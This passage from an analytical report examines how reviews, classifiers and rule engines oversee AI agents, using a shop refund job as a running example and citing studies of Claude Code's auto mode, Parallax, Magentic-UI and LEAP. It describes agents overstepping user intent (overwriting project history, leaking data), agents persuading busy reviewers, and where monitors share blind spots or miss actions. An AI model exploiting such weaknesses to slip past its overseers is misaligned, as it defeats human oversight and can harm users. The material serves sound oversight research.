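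Parallax combines fixed rules, a classifier and a language model other than the agent's, and these three checks ought to have different weaknesses. Fokou reports which check stopped each attack, but not how often the others would have missed it, so the results don't measure independence either. The shop could measure independence by giving the same faulty proposals to two checkers and counting how many get past both. For refund amounts, one checker should be the subtraction program, because its result doesn't depend on interpreting the word "overcharge".

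### Learning without acting

An agent that writes proposals also no longer sees the results of its actions. An agent that pays refunds directly finds out at once when the provider rejects a card and can adjust, while one that only proposes refunds may make the same mistake 200 times.

Whoever carries out the proposal can report back, as AgentX's Model Agent does when it returns its code, measurements and open questions for the next proposal. The shop could pay ten refunds, give the agent the provider's replies, and ask for a revised proposal for the other 190. This restores most of the feedback, but each round takes time and adds work for reviewers.

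Some work can't be judged from even a good description. In AgentX, one approved experiment collapsed during training, but the same code worked when the Model Agent ran it twice more. Among 189 experiments with several measured rounds, 111 improved after the first and 91 ended with a worse result than they had reached earlier, so an auditor could hardly have predicted which version would do best.

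Yang and colleagues therefore have the Auditor approve the question, the starting point and the test, and let the Model Agent try different solutions within those limits. This works because an experiment is harmless until someone uses the resulting model. The shop could similarly approve a trial of a new refund email on ten customers, if a bad email to ten people would do little damage.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) makes a related distinction between closed tasks and open institutions. A closed task, such as a puzzle with a known answer, largely comes with a way to check the solution. In an open institution, no single check is enough to establish that a result is good. A program can verify that a refund is $8, but somebody still has to decide whether an apology sounds sincere.

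### When the description and the action differ

A reviewer may approve a good plan that someone then carries out badly. If the proposal reads "refund everyone affected", a second agent interpreting it can pick the wrong column just as the first could. For refunds, the shop can avoid this by having an ordinary program pay exactly what is on the approved list, as with the preview token.

Proposals are harder to use when the work needs judgement. AgentX's Model Agent has to write code that no proposal can spell out in full, so the system checks the code against the agent's plan before training starts. A proposal to run a script should include a fingerprint of the script's contents, so that nobody can swap the file after approval. The reviewer still has to read the script, since a fingerprint can't show whether the code is harmful.

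Good writing can also make a weak action look convincing. An agent might describe a $16,000 payout as "a prompt and generous correction that protects customer trust", and a busy manager might approve it without much thought. Drexler warned in 2019 that competition could produce systems with "perversely seductive" behaviour, much as it produces news that spreads whether or not it is true. He suggested that systems offer options with different costs, benefits and risks, without optimising them to steer the choice. A shop that rated its agents by how many proposals managers accept would instead reward persuasion.

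Faramesh avoids the problem by removing the justification before checking the action against its rules. Parallax's judging model likewise receives only the action and its contents, without the conversation or any explanation. That makes it harder to persuade, but it also lacks the context to judge unclear cases. The model had misjudged all three attacks that got through the default setting, including a request to send data to a plausible-looking address.

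The shop could first show a human reviewer the amounts, the total and the price comparison from its own records, with the agent's reasons below them. AgentX's Auditor caught the false claim about the two models because it opened the code instead of relying on the draft. A refund reviewer should likewise open a few orders.

When an agent has to respond within seconds, there is no time to review a proposal. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be better for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving a car. The shop's live-chat replies are similar.

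## Do reviewers catch errors, and what does the waiting cost?

Staging areas, dry runs and proposals all depend on the reviewer noticing mistakes. Some of the best evidence on whether people do comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For a long time, it asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

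A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so that figure doesn't count errors either.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off all permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

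### A test with planted commands

Finding out what people miss requires planting an error. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block an action.

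| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers refused about 17% of them early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people tire of approving things. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. The refusal rate may have dropped because people who click quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

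The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also making the case for a change to its own product. Even if real users were three times as alert, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

The refund job is a little different because all 200 refunds are wrong in the same way. If the manager had to approve them one at a time, she would have 200 chances to notice the error, but once she had accepted $80 a few times, she would have little reason to look at the amount again.

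### Rules and second models

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the prompts with fixed rules and the classifier. The rules let the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, where the user can inspect the changes through version control. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it then reasons about the same information at more length.

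Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary tool calls by its staff, on real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

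Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is a big improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The testers' 13.6% is therefore a benchmark for people routinely clicking through prompts, not for a finance manager checking a batch of payments.

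Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

A fixed rule catches the mistakes it covers better than either kind of reviewer. The price-subtraction program would reject the two-hundredth $80 refund as reliably as the first, and it would cost almost nothing to run. It wouldn't catch a duplicate refund to a customer whom a clerk had already refunded by phone, so somebody would have to write another rule for that.

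### When two reviewers miss the same thing

Adding a person to the classifier would have made little difference in the planted-command test. Together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone.

The testers added so little partly because they caught so little, and partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, we would expect them to catch about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught 6. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Perhaps some of the commands were harder to recognize as dangerous.

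Two language models could share more blind spots than that. If each model misses 20% of bad proposals and the misses are unrelated, 4% of bad proposals get past both. If half of each model's misses come from a shared blind spot, 11% do. The shop would see two approvals in either case and might feel equally safe.

When Anthropic described auto mode, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agent it checked. Anthropic doesn't report how often the two make the same mistake, so it's hard to say which of these cases auto mode most resembles.

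Anthropic keeps the classifier from simply adopting the agent's view by showing it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The classifier was worse at spotting overeager actions when Anthropic included the explanations and results. This supports withholding the agent's justification, as Faramesh and Parallax do.

But it creates a different blind spot. In the refund job, this classifier would receive the instruction to refund 200 customers and a series of $80 refunds, but not the order records, since those are tool results. It therefore couldn't detect that the overcharge was $8. The subtraction program can catch the error because it reads the records. For the shop, giving the second reviewer different information may well matter more than choosing a different model.

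### Magentic-UI's simulated users

The action guard in Magentic-UI decides when to ask a person for approval. Mozannar and colleagues also tested whether a user's help improves the agent's work, using 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and calculations. A language model simulated the user by commenting on the agent's plan, answering the agent's questions, and supplying an answer if the agent had none.

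| Who helped the agent | Tasks completed correctly | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | None |
| A stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| An equally strong model with a human-written plan for the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The agent rarely asked for help and still did much better, which suggests that a little attention at the right moment can help a lot. But some of the gain is less impressive, because the user with the plan supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks and revealed the correct answer in 6% of the tasks where the agent did answer.

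The test is also weak evidence about whether reviewers catch dangerous actions, because it measured correct answers and used a simulated user, which doesn't get bored. Mozannar and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on the value of human feedback because a real person can step in at any time. That seems optimistic, since Anthropic's testers could have stepped in and mostly didn't.

The 12 real people in their other study checked the agent's work in very different ways. One read the code and looked at all the screenshots, while another glanced at results as they appeared. A third noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants did often edit the plan before the agent started. Together with the 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans, this suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a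 stream of small requests, although neither study compared how many errors people caught each way.

### What happens when the work doubles

Code reviewers have already had to deal with a large volume of work from AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

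Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46-fold, to AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so even that estimate is uncertain.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review, and the reviews changed:

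| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| With an automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the company merged 85% of pull requests, compared with 91% before, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. These results don't prove that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

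The figures can't support that. The merge rate measures how many changes pass review, so it is a poor guide to quality if review has become more lenient. Reversals count only the errors that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the whole change. He and colleagues also note that both measures miss service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality, but they didn't measure how many errors reviewers caught before or after the change.

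The study does show that a company can bypass a gate that gets in the way of a target. This one kept up mainly by sending work around its human reviewers. The reviewers who did look at the AI's work weren't necessarily careless. Pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

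Studies of other projects differ on whether AI-assisted work gets less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that work from four of five agents drew more comments than human work, even though projects merged the work of all five faster.

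### Why a busy reviewer causes long waits

A basic model of a queue shows why review becomes a bottleneck so suddenly. Suppose one reviewer can handle *C* proposals an hour, and *A* proposals arrive in an average hour. If *N* others are already there when a new one arrives, its average time from arrival to decision is

*W = (N + 1)/C*,

because the reviewer has to deal with the others first and then with the new one. The average number present is also *N = A·W*, since *A* proposals arrive each hour and each stays for *W* hours. Putting the two together gives

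*W = 1/(C − A)*.

The formula assumes that proposals arrive at random, that review times vary randomly, and that the process has been running for a long time. The wait depends on the reviewer's spare capacity, so it shoots up as that runs out. With a reviewer who can handle 10 an hour:

| Situation | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 8 proposals an hour | 30 minutes |
| 9.5 an hour | 2 hours |
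| 9.9 an hour | 10 hours |
| 9.5 an hour, but rules release 80% of them | 7 minutes |
| 9.5 an hour, with a second reviewer | 8 minutes |
| 9.5 an hour, but the reviewer spends half as long on each | 6 minutes |

When 9.9 proposals arrive an hour, the reviewer is idle for only 1% of the time, and about 99 proposals are waiting or under review. At 10 or more an hour, the backlog keeps growing. Making full use of the reviewer's time therefore creates a very long queue.

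The waits in the last three rows are nearly the same. Adding a second reviewer costs a salary, but people still review every proposal. The rules cost much less, but no person sees 7.6 of the 9.5 proposals that arrive each hour. The rest are probably harder than average. If they take 12 minutes each instead of six, the average wait is 19 minutes, still far better than two hours.

Spending half as long on each review is the dangerous option because it needs no extra resources and no one's approval. A reviewer with a two-hour backlog can nearly clear it by reading less carefully. The growing number of approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company may be an example, although reviewers can also read carefully and have no comments.

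Refunds also arrive in bursts rather than at random. If the support agent submits 200 separate proposals at once, the reviewer needs 20 working hours to clear them, and everybody else's proposals wait behind them.

### Agents that wait for people

Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports on a study of Anthropic's staff by Nathan Wilmers and three colleagues, in which agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for new instructions.

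In a 100-minute session of this kind, the agent works for 20 minutes and the other 80 are spent waiting. Making the agent twice as fast would save 10 minutes, while halving the waits would save 40.

This doesn't measure approval queues, however, because an agent may be waiting while its user reads the last answer, thinks about the next request or takes a break. An idle agent also costs little in itself. Diario TI reports that by August 2026, agents under the direct control of employees were logging six times the estimated working hours of the people using them. It is hard to reach that ratio without running several agents at once, so some were presumably waiting while their user dealt with another. Anthropic is not a typical workplace, and the researchers warn against applying its results to other companies.

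People seem to be the scarce resource here. BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, citing the same study, reports that work such as setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Tests like Cordon's, in which a fixed policy gives the approvals, don't count this human work.

### Holding less, and holding it together

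The simplest way to reduce the wait is to hold only irreversible effects. Suppose the refund job involves 200 order lookups, 200 ledger entries, 200 refunds and 200 emails. If the ledger has a reliable undo, the shop can let the lookups and ledger entries through and hold only the 400 refunds and emails. The risk is that someone misclassifies a call, or that other people act on a change before anyone reverses it.

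An action that is harmless by itself can also prepare a harmful one, as when an agent writes a script and later runs it. Unlike Parallax's engine, Anthropic's classifier is supposed to check what the agent wrote in the script before allowing it to run.

Even 400 held calls would take a reviewer 40 hours at 10 an hour, so the shop should also batch them. A single proposal containing 200 refunds and their emails needs only one decision and shows the total. But a reviewer can easily miss a few bad items in a long list. Suppose the agent has again included 12 customers who are owed nothing, making 212 in all, and the manager doesn't know how many to expect. If she checks 10 orders at random, she has a 45% chance of finding at least one of the 12. Checking 40 raises the chance to 92%. One careful check is enough to catch the wrong-column mistake, because it makes every order wrong.

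Batching also makes the first customer in each batch wait until the last refund has been added. If an agent issues a few refunds each hour, the shop might release one batch at noon and another at four, so the manager decides twice a day instead of throughout the day.

### Approving a scope

The manager can also approve a set of limits in advance and let the agent make any call that stays within them. She might allow it to refund exactly $8 on each of the 200 listed orders, only once per order, before the end of the day. The agent then doesn't have to wait for her again. This works well if the limits are narrow and software outside the agent enforces them.

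People don't always choose narrow scopes. According to Anthropic, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any command that starts Python. A Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or run other commands, so such a rule allows practically anything, even though it sounds specific. Auto mode ignores these rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

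A broad approval in ordinary words has the same weakness. "Sort out the overcharges" could cover an $8 refund, an $80 refund or a voucher, and both the agent and a second model may interpret it too broadly, as Anthropic's classifier did with "clean up the PR". The shop should write the scope as a list of orders, an exact amount, a total and an expiry time.

### Letting the agent work ahead

Instead of sitting idle, an agent can guess what the reviewer will decide and carry on with a copy of the system. If the guess is right, the later work is already done. If it's wrong, the software throws the work away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, measured this approach with a large language model in the reviewer's role. A much smaller model works ahead of it, in rounds:

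1. The small model guesses the next two or three actions and tries out any tools on a copy of the environment.
2. The large model works out what it would have done at each of those points, all at the same time.
3. The software keeps the guesses up to the first one that differs from the large model's choice. It uses the large model's action there and discards the rest.

Every action that counts is therefore one that the large model chose. If tools run quickly, the speedup is approximately

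*S = c/(β + D)*,

where *c* is the average number of steps kept per round, *β* is the time spent waiting for the large model and *D* is the time spent guessing. The last two are measured in ordinary steps of the large model. If a round keeps two steps, waits for 1.1 and spends 0.2 on guessing, the agent works about 1.5 times as fast.

After training on the large model's past actions, the small model matched it 64% to 75% of the time, up from 2% to 25% before training. Whole tasks ran 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast. Success rates didn't change in any consistent direction.

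A better guesser isn't always faster. When Xu and colleagues let the large model make its own guesses without its usual reasoning, it guessed about as well as the small model or better on two planning benchmarks, but each guess took more than three times as long. With one of the two large models, the speedups were only 1.16 and 1.13 times.

LEAP doesn't measure how much time an agent could save while it waits for a person. Its reviewer is a model that runs on the same hardware and answers quickly. In the 100-minute session above, making the agent 1.6 times as fast would save only 7.5 minutes.

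Needing fewer rounds of human review would save more time. Say the refund job has five stages, and each needs an approval that takes two hours. An agent that stops for each approval waits ten hours, while one that prepares all five stages on a copy and submits them together waits about two hours, plus the reviewer's extra reading time. If each stage independently has a 90% chance of approval, all five pass 59% of the time. Otherwise, the reviewer can stop at the first mistake, and the agent has to redo everything from that point.

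This puts a little pressure on the reviewer, who may hesitate to reject the first stage when the other four look finished. It also works only if the copy can supply the information the next stage needs. Xu and colleagues used plans that no tool carried out and test systems they could duplicate. The shop can't duplicate its payment provider. The agent can prepare the ledger on the copy, but as with the dry run, it has to leave the final emails until the provider replies.
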